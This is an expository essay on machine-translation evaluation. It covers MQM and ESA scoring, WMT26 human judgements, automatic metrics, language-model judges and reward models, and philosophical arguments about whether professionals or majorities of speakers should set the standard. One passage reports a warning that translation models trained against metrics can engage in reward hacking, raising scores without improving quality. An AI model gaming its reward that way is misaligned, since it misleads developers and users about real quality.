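# Whose standard should a machine follow when it judges a translation?

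## How translations are judged, and how a machine learns to judge them

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text from one language into another. Developers need to know whether a new version translates better than the last, and buyers need to know which program to trust with a contract or a medical leaflet. Both depend on evaluation, in which a person scores a sample of translations or a second program scores all of them. A person who scores translations, or marks the errors in them, is called a rater. Some raters are professional translators or linguists. Others are crowd workers, whom companies hire online for small tasks and who usually have no training in translation.

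Competent raters disagree partly because some are careless, but also because they apply different standards. Whether a translation counts as right or wrong depends on the standard, which may be a written rule or the judgement of a group of people. Lawyers and laypeople apply different standards to the same contract, and readers in Havana and Santiago apply different ones to the same bus timetable. A program that scores translations, or learns from people's scores, has to follow somebody's standard.

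### Adequacy, fluency and the many right answers

Evaluators usually separate two qualities. Adequacy, which some writers call accuracy or fidelity, is how far a translation preserves the meaning of the source text. Fluency is how natural and grammatical it is in the target language. For example, "El tren llega tarde" is a fluent but inadequate Spanish translation of "The bus is late", because "tren" means "train". "El autobús es tarde" is adequate but not fluent, because a Spanish speaker can work out what it means but wouldn't say it that way.

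It is not obvious how to weigh accuracy against naturalness. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, raise the case of a translation that sounds somewhat more natural than its rival but is slightly inaccurate. A deeper difficulty, they note, is that the set of correct answers for any source text is "large and usually unknown". For "The bus is late", Spanish has at least three ordinary ways of expressing the lateness ("llega tarde", "viene con retraso", "se ha retrasado") and at least three nouns for the bus, which makes at least nine sentences even without changing the word order. Since they have no complete list of correct answers, evaluators often choose a single translation as a model, called a reference, and measure how close other translations come to it. A correct translation then loses points if it differs from the reference.

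The three nouns differ by dialect, a variety of a language that a regional or social group uses, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. "Guagua" is the natural word for a bus in Cuba, but in Chile it means a baby. "Camión" is natural in Mexico, but in most other countries it means a truck. Spanish speakers nearly everywhere understand "autobús", though it isn't the word a Cuban would normally use. A translation with "autobús" is therefore slightly less fluent for a Cuban reader, while one with "guagua" is less adequate for a Chilean reader, because "La guagua viene con retraso" may sound as if a baby is overdue.

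In a second example, readers differ by training rather than place. In an English contract, "consideration" means the thing of value that each side gives in return for the other's promise. A lay reader who compares the contract with its Spanish translation will probably accept "consideración", a Spanish word that looks like the English one but in everyday use means respect or careful thought. A lawyer wants a term such as "contraprestación", which means what one party gives in exchange for what it receives. The lawyer is a specialist here, meaning someone trained in the subject of the text, whether or not they translate.

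### From direct scores to marked errors

Attempts to score translations are as old as the field of machine translation, and Freitag and colleagues trace their history. The 1966 ALPAC report to the United States government defined an evaluation method based on "intelligibility" and "fidelity". In the 1990s, evaluations by ARPA, the American defence research agency, combined adequacy, fluency and comprehension into an overall score. In 2006, at the first evaluation campaign of what is now the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), participating researchers rated adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. WMT ranked translations against one another from 2008 to 2016, then moved in 2017 to scores on a continuous scale that emphasised adequacy. To save money, it used researchers and crowd workers as raters.

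Direct scoring is the simplest method in use. The rater reads a segment of the source text, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and its translation, with the rest of the document in view, then picks a number. On the 0 to 6 scale that Freitag and colleagues used, a 6 means that the translation matches the source's meaning completely and its grammar is correct. A 4 means that it keeps most of the meaning, perhaps with some grammar mistakes, a 2 that it misses significant parts, and a 0 that it loses nearly all the information. The translation system's score is the average over all segments.

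WMT's version ran from 0 to 100. The organisers also published standardised scores, which adjust for each rater's own average and spread, so that systems aren't penalised for being assigned a harsh rater. Standardising doesn't resolve disagreements over a particular word. If a Chilean gives the "guagua" sentence a 2 and a Cuban gives it a 6, their scores still differ after standardising, and neither score shows the reason.

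Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) was an attempt to get at the reasons. Two European research projects developed it between 2012 and 2018, and Freitag and colleagues adapted it for machine translation. Six professionals worked on each of two language pairs, English into German and Chinese into English, with three of them on every segment. All were native speakers of the target language. A rater highlights every error in the segment, up to a limit of five, and gives each one a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale, with finer subdivisions) and a severity. "Major" is for actual errors of translation or grammar, "minor" for smaller imperfections, and "neutral" for purely subjective opinions about the translation. Each mark then receives a weight:

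| Severity | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Segment too garbled to mark error by error ("non-translation") | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

Each rater's score for a segment is the sum of the weights of that rater's marks. The final score is the average across raters and ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 25.

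Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. The choice was statistical, and nobody measured how much more harm a major error does to a reader. They also dropped a fourth grade, "critical", which many MQM schemes include, arguing that its definition often depends on context and that raters would draw the line between critical and major subjectively.

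Two raters can score "La guagua viene con retraso" differently. One who takes the sentence to be about a baby marks a major accuracy error, which scores 5. One who knows the Cuban usage, and would merely have chosen "autobús", marks a neutral remark, which scores 0. Both have followed the method correctly and used the same table of weights. The scores differ because the raters chose different severity labels before applying the weights. To call an objection "purely subjective", a rater must already have decided that the word is not wrong, which is the point in dispute. The scores for "consideración" are also 5 and 0, because the lawyer marks a major terminology error and the lay reader marks nothing.

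Translation systems often score so close together that a labelling habit can reorder them. In the English–German results of Freitag and colleagues, five competing systems scored between 2.25 and 2.48, where lower is better. Suppose the best of the five used a regional word in one segment out of twenty, and every rater called it a major error, which adds five points to that segment. Its average would rise by 0.25, and it would drop from first of the five to last. This calculation uses German results rather than Spanish ones, so it only gives a sense of scale.

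MQM is slow, and since 2024 WMT has mostly used a lighter method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). The rater still highlights errors, but grades them only as minor or major, without categories, and then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100. The rater chooses this score directly instead of calculating it from weighted errors, and highlights the errors first in order to look closely at the translation. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a comparison of automatic evaluators, describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards of WMT's campaigns.

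*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reprints the ESA guidelines, which define a minor error as one where style, grammar or word choice could be better, and a major error as a significant change of meaning or a passage that is hard to understand. A score of 33 means a flawed translation with substantial issues, 66 a good one with small issues, and 100 a perfect one. There is no neutral grade. A Cuban rater may well leave the "guagua" sentence unmarked and give it 100, while a Chilean marks a major error and gives it, say, 33. Combining several people's judgements into one figure is called aggregation, and the usual method is to take the mean. Here the mean is 66.5, which on this scale describes a good translation with small issues of grammar, fluency or consistency, though neither rater thinks that.

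### From human scores to a machine's score

Human evaluation costs too much to repeat every time a developer changes something, so researchers build programs, called automatic metrics, to predict the scores human raters would give. The oldest kind only counts overlapping words or letters between a translation and a reference, so if the reference has "autobús", it marks down both "guagua" and "camión". Most current metrics are neural networks that have already been trained on many languages. To turn such a network into a metric, a developer gives it a source text and a translation, sometimes with a reference, and it produces a score. The training procedure adjusts the network slightly to bring that score closer to the human one, and repeats this for many thousands of examples. Afterwards the network can score translations that no person has rated.

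Training builds whatever standard the raters applied into the network, without recording what that standard was. If half the raters gave a translation 5 error points and half gave it none, and the training minimises squared error, the best single prediction is 2.5.

Metrics also make mistakes that have nothing to do with disputed standards. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. For 54 of the 198 documents to be translated from English into Kazakh, a selector built on two well-known metrics, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, picked text in the wrong language, and 51 of those picks were in Russian. No Kazakh reader would accept fluent Russian as a Kazakh translation. Adding a program that identifies languages and subtracts points for the wrong one removed every wrong-language choice, but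 the program also mistook correct Indonesian for Malay, a close relative, and so penalised good translations. Kanojia and colleagues also checked three metrics against people's scores from the previous year. Given two translations of the same segment, the metrics agreed with the human preference in 56 to 58 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. They were more useful for ranking whole systems, MetricX most of all, though their rankings still agreed only loosely with people's.

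A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that a developer prompts with the source text, one or more translations and instructions much like those a human rater would receive. It returns a score, a list of errors or a choice. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that produces several candidate translations and uses round-robin voting to compare each with every other. The system's choices agreed much better with human judgements than those made by more standard metric-based methods. *Beyond Prompts* found that several principles for building judges carry over between MQM, ESA and a newer method called RATE, and between different pools of annotators.

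A machine judge that takes a prompt can get its standard from the prompt or from its training. A developer can state in the prompt that the readers are Chilean or that the text is a contract. If the prompt does not mention the readers, the judge uses whatever standard it learned in training, which is much harder to inspect.

The third descendant of human scores is the reward model, which developers use to train other models. Raters typically see two or more outputs for the same request and say which they prefer. The reward model is a network that gives each output a single number, and its training pushes the number of the preferred output above that of the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then puts the number to work:

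1. The model under training produces translations of a source text.
2. The reward model gives each one a number.
3. The training procedure makes high-scoring translations more probable in future and low-scoring ones less so, usually with a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it began.
4. The cycle repeats over a great many texts.

Suppose seven Mexican and three Cuban raters compare Spanish translations of "The bus is late". The Mexican word "camión" wins most of its comparisons with the Cuban "guagua" and gets the higher score. RLHF uses only this score, which doesn't show how the raters were split, and shifts the model towards "camión". How far the model shifts depends on the mathematics of the training and the size of the penalty. A Cuban who later asks for a translation without mentioning Cuba will tend to get "camión".

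An automatic metric can replace the reward model in this cycle, but its blind spots then matter more because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, warn that metrics are less accurate for the best current systems and are open to "reward-hacking", where a model learns to raise the score without raising the quality. The Russian texts in the Kazakh set show a mild form of the problem, since Kanojia and colleagues used the metrics only to pick the top scorer from a couple of dozen candidates. They caution, though, that developers may already have tuned the systems that produced those candidates on metrics from the same families.

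### How people judged translations for WMT26

The largest recent test of human judgement is the evaluation for WMT 2026. WMT (2026) listed 23 language pairs in its plans for the general translation task and promised that people would judge every system except broken outliers, without first using automatic metrics to screen systems out.

Those plans settled some of the questions about standards before any rater began. Several targets are particular varieties: Egyptian Arabic, Chinese as written in Taiwan, and Eastern Armenian. The organisers specified Eastern Armenian only in April. Spanish is not on the list. Each text also came with instructions, for example on formality or glossary use, and a translation that ignores them counts as wrong. So if a glossary paired "consideration" with "contraprestación", every rater would have to count "consideración" as an error, whether or not they were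 a lawyer.

The raters used contrastive ESA, a new form of ESA that shows several translations of the same document side by side. Scores now move in steps of five, and each band has a fuller description. A score from 85 to 100, for instance, means that the translation conveys the meaning completely and reads perfectly naturally, while a score from 0 to 20 means that it violates the meaning or is incoherent. Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on English–Japanese translations with professional translators, whom they describe as similar to the WMT annotators. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Appearing next to a stronger translation lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, which is small compared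 with most of the gaps between systems.

Zouhar and colleagues treat the smaller gap between raters as a gain in quality, which must be right where the disagreements removed were slips of attention. The gain would be less clear if the raters were Cubans and Chileans, who might disagree because their Spanish differs. The remaining gap of 17 points is also wide. In the same condition, raters who scored the same translation twice differed from themselves by about 10 points, so individual inconsistency explains a good part of the gap, though apparently not all of it.

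To save effort, WMT used dynamic sampling, which "gradually samples weaker systems less and less", as WMT (2026) explains to participants in a related task. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, which three of the organisers co-wrote, works out one such scheme. Every system first gets a few judgements. After that, the chance that a system is judged next is proportional to one divided by its current rank. With four systems, the leader receives 48 per cent of further judgements, and the others 24, 16 and 12 per cent. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this allocation is the best one for getting the top of the ranking right.

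Two definitions in that mathematics bear on whose judgement counts. The "true" ranking is the one that would result if people scored every output of every system, so it reflects the standard of whichever raters do the scoring. And when the scheme fills in missing scores, it treats each score as the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and random noise, with no term for the rater. If a Chilean scores "guagua" low because of what the word means in Chile, the formula can only treat that as noise.

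Kanojia and colleagues, who entered their own selected translations in the competition, recomputed its results from the organisers' released data. They count 102,060 judgements over 48 systems, with 561,481 highlighted errors, of which 49.1 per cent are major and the rest minor. Across the sixteen language pairs they study, they report 383 annotators, none of whom supplied more than 3.8 per cent of the judgements. The field for the type of error is always empty, so the data show where a rater objected and how strongly, but not whether the objection was to a wrong meaning or to a word from another country's variety of the language. About four fifths of the translated segments had only one round of annotation, so disagreements over them could not have been detected.

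The ranking of systems depends on how their scores are combined, even when the individual scores stay the same. Kanojia and colleagues found no statement of how the official result combines the scores, so they tried two methods. When every segment counted equally, their own entry came thirteenth of 44 systems, with 75.8 points. When they averaged within each document first, so that every document counted equally, it came twentieth, with 67.4. The results differed because raters judged each spoken document, a short video, as a single segment, whereas one software document could contribute up to 37. Machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth place to second when documents counted equally. Translations that people had made from scratch came first under both methods.

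These human scores are the target for the next generation of metrics. In its competition for automatic metrics, WMT (2026) ranks the entrants by how closely their predictions correlate with the contrastive ESA scores. For some language pairs, the entrants may also consult references, but these are machine translations that people have corrected or programs have selected. Kanojia and colleagues ran into a problem with program-selected references. About 23 per cent of theirs came from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, and GPT-5.5 came first when they ranked all the systems by overlap with those references, although human raters had put it eighth.

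## Professional translators or the majority of speakers

An average gives every rater's score the same weight, so whoever chooses the raters strongly influences the result. One policy is to choose professional translators, because they know more about translation. Another is to ask as many ordinary speakers as possible and follow the majority, because a language belongs to everyone who speaks it.

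### The case for professionals

"Actualmente vive en Lima" is Spanish for "He currently lives in Lima". A beginner or a weak translation program might translate it as "He actually lives in Lima". The English is natural, so a reader who knows no Spanish has no reason to object. Even a reader who knows some Spanish may accept it, because "actualmente" looks like "actually". A professional translator has probably corrected this mistake many times.

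A rater can't judge adequacy without reading both the source and the translation well. Professionals read both closely and know where translations tend to go wrong. They distrust words that look alike in the two languages, and they check that a "not" in the middle of a long sentence hasn't been dropped.

Professional translators can also justify their verdicts. A translator who rejects "consideración" can explain the legal sense of the English word "consideration" and offer "contraprestación" instead. Anyone who disagrees then has a specific claim to dispute, which a low score alone doesn't provide. The WMT26 data don't record such reasons. Freitag and colleagues found that professionals and crowd workers rank the same systems differently, though this difference alone doesn't show which group is right.

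In many countries anyone may work as a translator, so the industry has tried to write down what qualifies a person. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), better known by its number, ISO 17100, is an international standard for translation companies. It lists six competences that a translator must have: the ability to translate, command of both languages, research skills, knowledge of both cultures, technical skills and an understanding of the subject. A company that follows the standard must also hold documents showing that each translator meets at least one of three conditions:

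- a degree in translation
- a degree in another field and two years of full-time experience in translating
- five years of full-time experience in translating

CEN's *Translation services* (2017), the European edition of an amendment, specifies that the first condition also covers degrees in linguistics or language studies, and equivalent qualifications with significant translation training. ISO last confirmed the standard in 2020 and now lists it for revision.

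ISO 17100 separates two ways of checking a translation. A reviser compares it with the source, and must meet all the requirements for translators and have experience in the subject. A reviewer reads only the translation, and must be a specialist in the subject. Under these rules, a good general translator who had never worked on legal texts could not revise the contract with "consideración" in it. ISO wrote the rules for companies that sell human translations and excluded machine translations that people correct afterwards, but the rules still give a fair idea of what the industry means by a professional.

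### Who certifies the experts

A sceptic can object that mostly other experts decide who counts as an expert. Translators teach and examine translators. In Britain the Association of Translation Companies has endorsed two qualifications from the Chartered Institute of Linguists as strong evidence that a translator meets the ISO requirements, which a committee on translation wrote. Each of these organisations may do its work well. But if the whole profession had a blind spot, or just a taste for formal wording, teachers would pass it on to students, examiners would reward it, and raters would build it into their scores. Objections from ordinary readers would not count, because those readers are unqualified.

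The condition of five years' experience requires no examiner, but it depends on paying clients, who usually hire a translator because they can't read one of the two languages. They may pay for years without noticing the errors. Certifying the company doesn't guarantee good translations either. According to *ISO 17100 FAQs*, from Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, the standard concerns process and "does not define quality of work in a specific language pair".

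The best reply is to concede that certification is circular and rely on reasons instead. A certificate only helps predict whose verdicts will be good, and other people can check those verdicts. Someone without a certificate who doubts the objection to "consideración" can look up which word Spanish contracts and civil codes use. They can also show the clause to a Spanish reader who hasn't seen the English and ask what the buyer has to do. If the reader answers that the buyer must show respect, the translation has failed. Medicine is circular in the same way, since doctors examine doctors, but whether patients recover is a separate check on doctors' judgments.

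This reply is strong for adequacy but much weaker for fluency. Many Spanish speakers in the Americas say "aplicar a un trabajo" to mean "apply for a job". Traditional teachers consider it a bad copy of the English and prefer "solicitar un trabajo". The sceptic has a point here, because a professional who marks the phrase as an error can't point to any reader who would misunderstand it, and can only cite a style guide or the opinion of other professionals.

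### The case for the majority

Linguists would mostly side with the people who say "aplicar". They treat grammars and dictionaries as records of how people speak, so if a rule conflicts with what most speakers do, they correct the rule. On this view, a phrase is correct if millions of people use and understand it.

Philosophers have given this view a deeper basis. The sounds and spellings of most words have no inherent connection to their meanings, so the connection must come from the people who use them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who has learnt to bring one when he hears the word. To understand the word is to know what the two men do with it. Wittgenstein later proposes that what a word means is usually, though not always, just how people use it. In *Forms of Life*, Hacker (2015) describes this as a shift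 from seeing language as a kind of calculus to seeing it as an anthropologist would.

The American philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, which driving on the right illustrates. Everyone in the country drives on the right and expects everyone else to. Drivers have much the same interests, and each wants to keep to the right as long as the others do. Driving on the left would have worked equally well if everyone had done that. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

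Lewis later applied a revised version to language. On his account, a group uses a language when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. They try to say only what is true in that language, and they believe what others say in it, because they want to communicate. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks, 2008) adapts this to single sentences. Roughly, a sentence means p in a group if members who say it ordinarily believe p, members who hear it ordinarily come to believe p, and each expects this of the others. On this view, a professional who insists on some other meaning is wrong about the language, regardless of qualifications.

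There is also a practical argument for following the majority of speakers, since people make translations for readers and very few readers are translators. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97 per cent of the people who use machine translation are not professionals, so it would be odd to adjust every translation to the taste of the remaining 0.03 per cent.

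These arguments support judging a translation by how most speakers use words, rather than by how most of them vote on it. Wittgenstein distinguished agreement in the language people use from agreement in their opinions, and a rater's score is an opinion. Under Lewis's account, we should look at what Spanish speakers come to believe when they read "consideración", and most will think of respect or careful thought. Their usage therefore counts against the translation. If most lay raters accept it anyway, they have probably misunderstood the English word, and Spanish speakers have no special authority over what terms in English contracts mean.

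A majority can also misread its own language. One objection to Lewis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry is that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences and can't have a separate convention for each. The natural explanation is that they work out what a new sentence means from its words and grammar. Most sentences in a translated contract are new to their readers, and a long clause with two exceptions is easy to misread. Even if usage settles what "plazo" (a time limit) means, most people may still misunderstand when the time limit in clause 14 expires.

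Lewis also defines a convention as holding within a particular group. Calling a bus a "guagua" follows the Cuban convention but breaks the Chilean one. Pooling the votes of all Spanish speakers would let speakers in the largest countries overrule both, and nothing in Lewis's account justifies that.

### When a majority is likely to be right

Another argument for the majority is statistical. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what people now call his jury theorem. It concerns a choice between two answers, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and makes three assumptions:

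1. One of the answers is correct.
2. The raters judge independently, so that one rater's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is.
3. Each rater is right more often than not, and all are equally likely to be right.

Given these assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100 per cent.

If three raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent, with the 3 included because any of the three may be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its total chance of being right is 64.8 per cent. That chance rises to about 75 per cent with eleven raters and about 98 per cent with 101.

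The same arithmetic shows that a majority does worse than a single rater when raters are usually wrong. If each of the three raters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right in 6.4 + 28.8 = 35.2 per cent of cases. With 101 such raters, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. A large panel therefore helps only if its members are right more than half the time on the kind of question they face.

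The assumption that one answer is correct is hard to reconcile with the argument from usage. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of all such theorems. The vote is a way of finding the correct answer, so that answer has to exist independently of the vote, but according to the argument from usage, the speakers make it correct. Someone who defines the natural Spanish phrase as the one most speakers prefer can still use a panel of raters, but only as an opinion poll, where more raters give a better estimate of what everyone would say. A poll is a sensible way to judge fluency, but it can't establish what "consideration" means in an English contract, because that doesn't depend on what the panel thinks.

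Raters are independent less often than people expect. Even if they never meet or see one another's scores, they may make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such reasons common causes, and its examples include shared evidence and a shared language. For "consideración", the common cause is the spelling of the two words, which every rater sees.

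Suppose that nine segments in ten are ordinary, and that a lay rater judges 90 per cent of them correctly. The tenth contains a misleading lookalike, and a lay rater judges only 10 per cent of such segments correctly. Overall, each rater is right 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If eleven such raters were independent, Condorcet's formula would make their majority right in 99.3 per cent of cases. But the majority gets nearly all the ordinary segments right and nearly all the lookalikes wrong, so it is right about 90 per cent of the time. That is better than a single rater, but adding more raters would not improve it.

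Which assumption fails depends on how one groups the segments. Across the whole set, each rater is right more often than not, but the raters are not independent, because they all go wrong on the same segments. Within the lookalikes alone, their errors may well be independent, but each rater is wrong nine times out of ten. The encyclopedia's entry describes this as a general dilemma, because taking more of the common causes into account makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that people are right more often than not in every situation. It concludes that the two assumptions almost never hold together. The entry therefore rejects the claim that a huge crowd is infallible, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

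### Estimating each rater's reliability

A researcher who doesn't want to choose between professionals and the majority might hope to find out from the scores themselves who is reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this. They had medicine in mind, and their example used anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients and sometimes disagreed. Researchers now often use the method, or a descendant of it, to combine the labels of crowd workers. It goes as follows:

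1. Guess the correct answer for each item, for example by taking the majority's answer.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the correct answers again, giving more weight to the raters who now seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The method is good at finding careless people, even when no one knows any of the correct answers in advance. On a question with two answers, someone who clicks at random will agree with the others about half the time, so the calculation will give that person's votes almost no weight.

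Now suppose that nine lay raters and two lawyers judge 100 translated segments. Eighty of them are ordinary, and there each rater, lay or lawyer, makes four slips, never enough of them on one segment to change the majority's answer. The other twenty contain "consideración" or a similar mistake. All nine lay raters accept these and both lawyers reject them. With the majority's answers as the first guess, the method produces these estimates:

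| | Matches on 80 ordinary segments | Matches on 20 legal segments | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy, if the lawyers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 76 | 20 | 96% | 76% |
| Each lawyer | 76 | 0 | 76% | 96% |

The estimates rank the lay raters above the lawyers, which is the wrong way round, and the next step makes this worse by giving the lawyers' votes less weight. In a simplified version of the method, with one accuracy figure per rater and even odds at the start, each vote multiplies the odds for its answer by the rater's chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. This factor is 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24 for a lay rater and 0.76 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 3.17 for a lawyer. The odds that "consideración" is acceptable are then 24⁹ ÷ 3.17², or about 260 billion to one. Further rounds change nothing, so the final result is a high-confidence estimate that the lawyers are unreliable.

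Correcting the first guess isn't enough here. Even with the actual accuracies, the simplified method would give odds of 3.17⁹ ÷ 24², or about 56 to one, in favour of the mistake. It treats the nine lay votes as separate pieces of evidence, like the votes in Condorcet's theorem, when they all come from one misunderstanding. Estimating accuracy separately for legal segments doesn't help either, because the lawyers never agree with the majority on those segments.

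Agreement between raters can show who is careless but not which of two consistent groups is right. The researcher can settle the disagreement by supplying the correct answers for some of the legal segments. The lay raters would then do badly on those segments, and a version that estimates accuracy separately for legal text would favour the lawyers' ratings. But a researcher who asks lawyers to write those answers has already chosen the lawyers' standard.

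### Readers who don't know the source language

The worked examples assume that lay readers will miss some of the same errors. Xiao and colleagues tested how well lay readers notice errors. They invited visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. Each of the 452 participants saw four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, they said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and rated their confidence. Then they learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

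The first and last translations were correct, and the two in the middle contained errors. Some participants saw errors of fluency, others saw errors of adequacy that didn't affect the choice of picture, and the rest saw errors of adequacy that did. One message in the last group read "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", meaning that the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The correct picture showed a floor with characters all over it. The translation began "Write letters and signs", and the wrong picture showed a wall of sticky notes about words from other languages.

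Participants highly proficient in Spanish noticed all three kinds of error, and misleading translations did not significantly reduce their accuracy in choosing pictures. Those with some Spanish noticed fluency errors but missed both kinds of adequacy error. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice any errors, not even awkward English that native speakers had spotted when Xiao and colleagues prepared the material. Both of these groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but the type of error did not significantly affect participants' confidence. Participants misled by a bad translation were more likely to report comparing it with the Spanish, but the comparison did not help those without good Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people often rely on a poor translation because they cannot check it, even when they don't assume it is correct.

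Only 36 participants reported high proficiency and 63 reported none. Each group was spread over three kinds of error, which leaves roughly a dozen highly proficient people and twenty with no proficiency for each kind, so the exact pattern may not appear in a larger study. The participants were also museum visitors who volunteered, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that they looked at the translations more carefully than most users would. If so, the study probably understates how much people miss in everyday life.

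When readers don't know the source language, the translation itself is the common cause of their judgments. Everyone who trusts "Write letters" has the same reason to choose the sticky notes, so even a majority of a thousand readers can't correct the error. A panel of such readers should therefore not judge adequacy. This supports only part of the case for professionals, however, because Xiao and colleagues compared people by how much Spanish they knew and did not test whether trained translators do better than bilingual people without that training.

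Readers' satisfaction is also a poor substitute for adequacy. On a five-point scale, participants' average willingness to use the translator again was 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors. The gaps are small, and the one between the first two is not statistically significant. A metric trained on such ratings would penalise a clumsy phrase about as much as a mistake that sent the reader to the wrong part of the museum. Moreover, these participants knew they had gone wrong because the experimenters told them, and most users of translation apps get no such correction.

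Lay readers can provide evidence of what a translation leads them to do. An evaluator can ask them to choose a picture, or to say when a payment is due, and count how many get it right. This measures a translation's effect on the people it is for, without asking them to judge a text they can't read. The evaluator still needs an answer key from people who know the source language. Xiao and colleagues checked their answer key with people they recruited online, whom they describe only as proficient Spanish speakers.

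## Specialised terms and the authority of the people who use them

Knowing both languages well does not always qualify someone to set the standard for a translation. Suppose a gardening guide tells readers to plant elms along a wall, and the Spanish translation tells them to plant "hayas", which are beeches. Many people who grew up with both languages couldn't identify either tree in a park, and might miss the mistake. The translation is still wrong, because the Spanish word for an elm is "olmo". Philosophers have tried to explain how a word can have a definite meaning for people who don't know what it applies to. Their explanation gives specialists an authority that doesn't depend on formal credentials.

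### Relying on other speakers

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each was the same, roughly that of a common tree that loses its leaves. Yet "elm" and "beech" weren't synonyms when he used them, because he would have been wrong if he had pointed at a beech and said "That's an elm". So the concepts in his head didn't settle what his words meant.

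Philosophers had usually assumed both that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that the meaning determines the word's extension, the set of things it is true of. To show that these assumptions conflict, Putnam imagined a planet like Earth where people had switched the words "elm" and "beech". A man there could match Putnam molecule for molecule and have all the same thoughts, yet his word "elm" would apply to beeches. Something outside the two men's minds must therefore explain why their words apply to different trees.

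Putnam thought that speakers rely on other people when they use words like "elm", and he called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared a community to a factory in which some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. The wearers needn't learn the test, because they can rely on those who know it. Putnam hypothesised that every linguistic community has some such terms, though he allowed that others, such as "chair", need no experts.

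A rater who isn't a botanist can still apply this to the gardening guide by looking up "elm" in a bilingual dictionary, which records what people who know trees have worked out. But a group of raters who can't tell the trees apart can't settle the question from their own impressions, however large the group is.

### The arthritis case

Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, extended the argument about what words apply to so that it also covered what people believe. The main example in Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) is a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows a good deal about it, including that stiff joints are a symptom and that the disease comes in several kinds, but he also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and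 asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge then changes only the man's community. The man has the same body, pains and history, and up to his visit to the doctor he has heard and spoken the same words. But in this community, doctors, dictionary makers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments too, so the standard use covers what he says about his thigh.

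In the first case, the man has a false belief about arthritis. In the second, Burge argues, he has no beliefs about arthritis, because neither his word "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means that disease. He believes something else, which may well be true. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so the difference in his beliefs must come from the people around him. Burge is best known for defending this position, called anti-individualism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*.

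A translator would have to treat the two cases differently. In the first, "I have arthritis in my thigh" should become "Tengo artritis en el muslo", which preserves the mistake and lets a Spanish-speaking doctor correct it. In the second, "artritis" would be too narrow, and an everyday word such as "reuma", which people use loosely for aches in joints and muscles, would be closer. The sentence and the speaker's state of mind are the same in both cases, so the translator cannot use them to decide which word is right.

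Burge's patient is only one man, and any dictionary could have corrected him. Whether a majority can be wrong about an everyday word also depends on how its members respond to correction. Suppose six in ten English speakers thought arthritis could occur in the thigh, but nearly all of them would back down, as the patient did, when a doctor corrected them. They would be wrong by a standard they accept themselves. How people use a word includes whose corrections they accept, so the argument from usage can itself favour the doctors here. If the six in ten listened to the doctor and kept using the word as before, it would probably have acquired a second, broader sense, over which doctors had no special authority.

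### Objections to deferring to specialists

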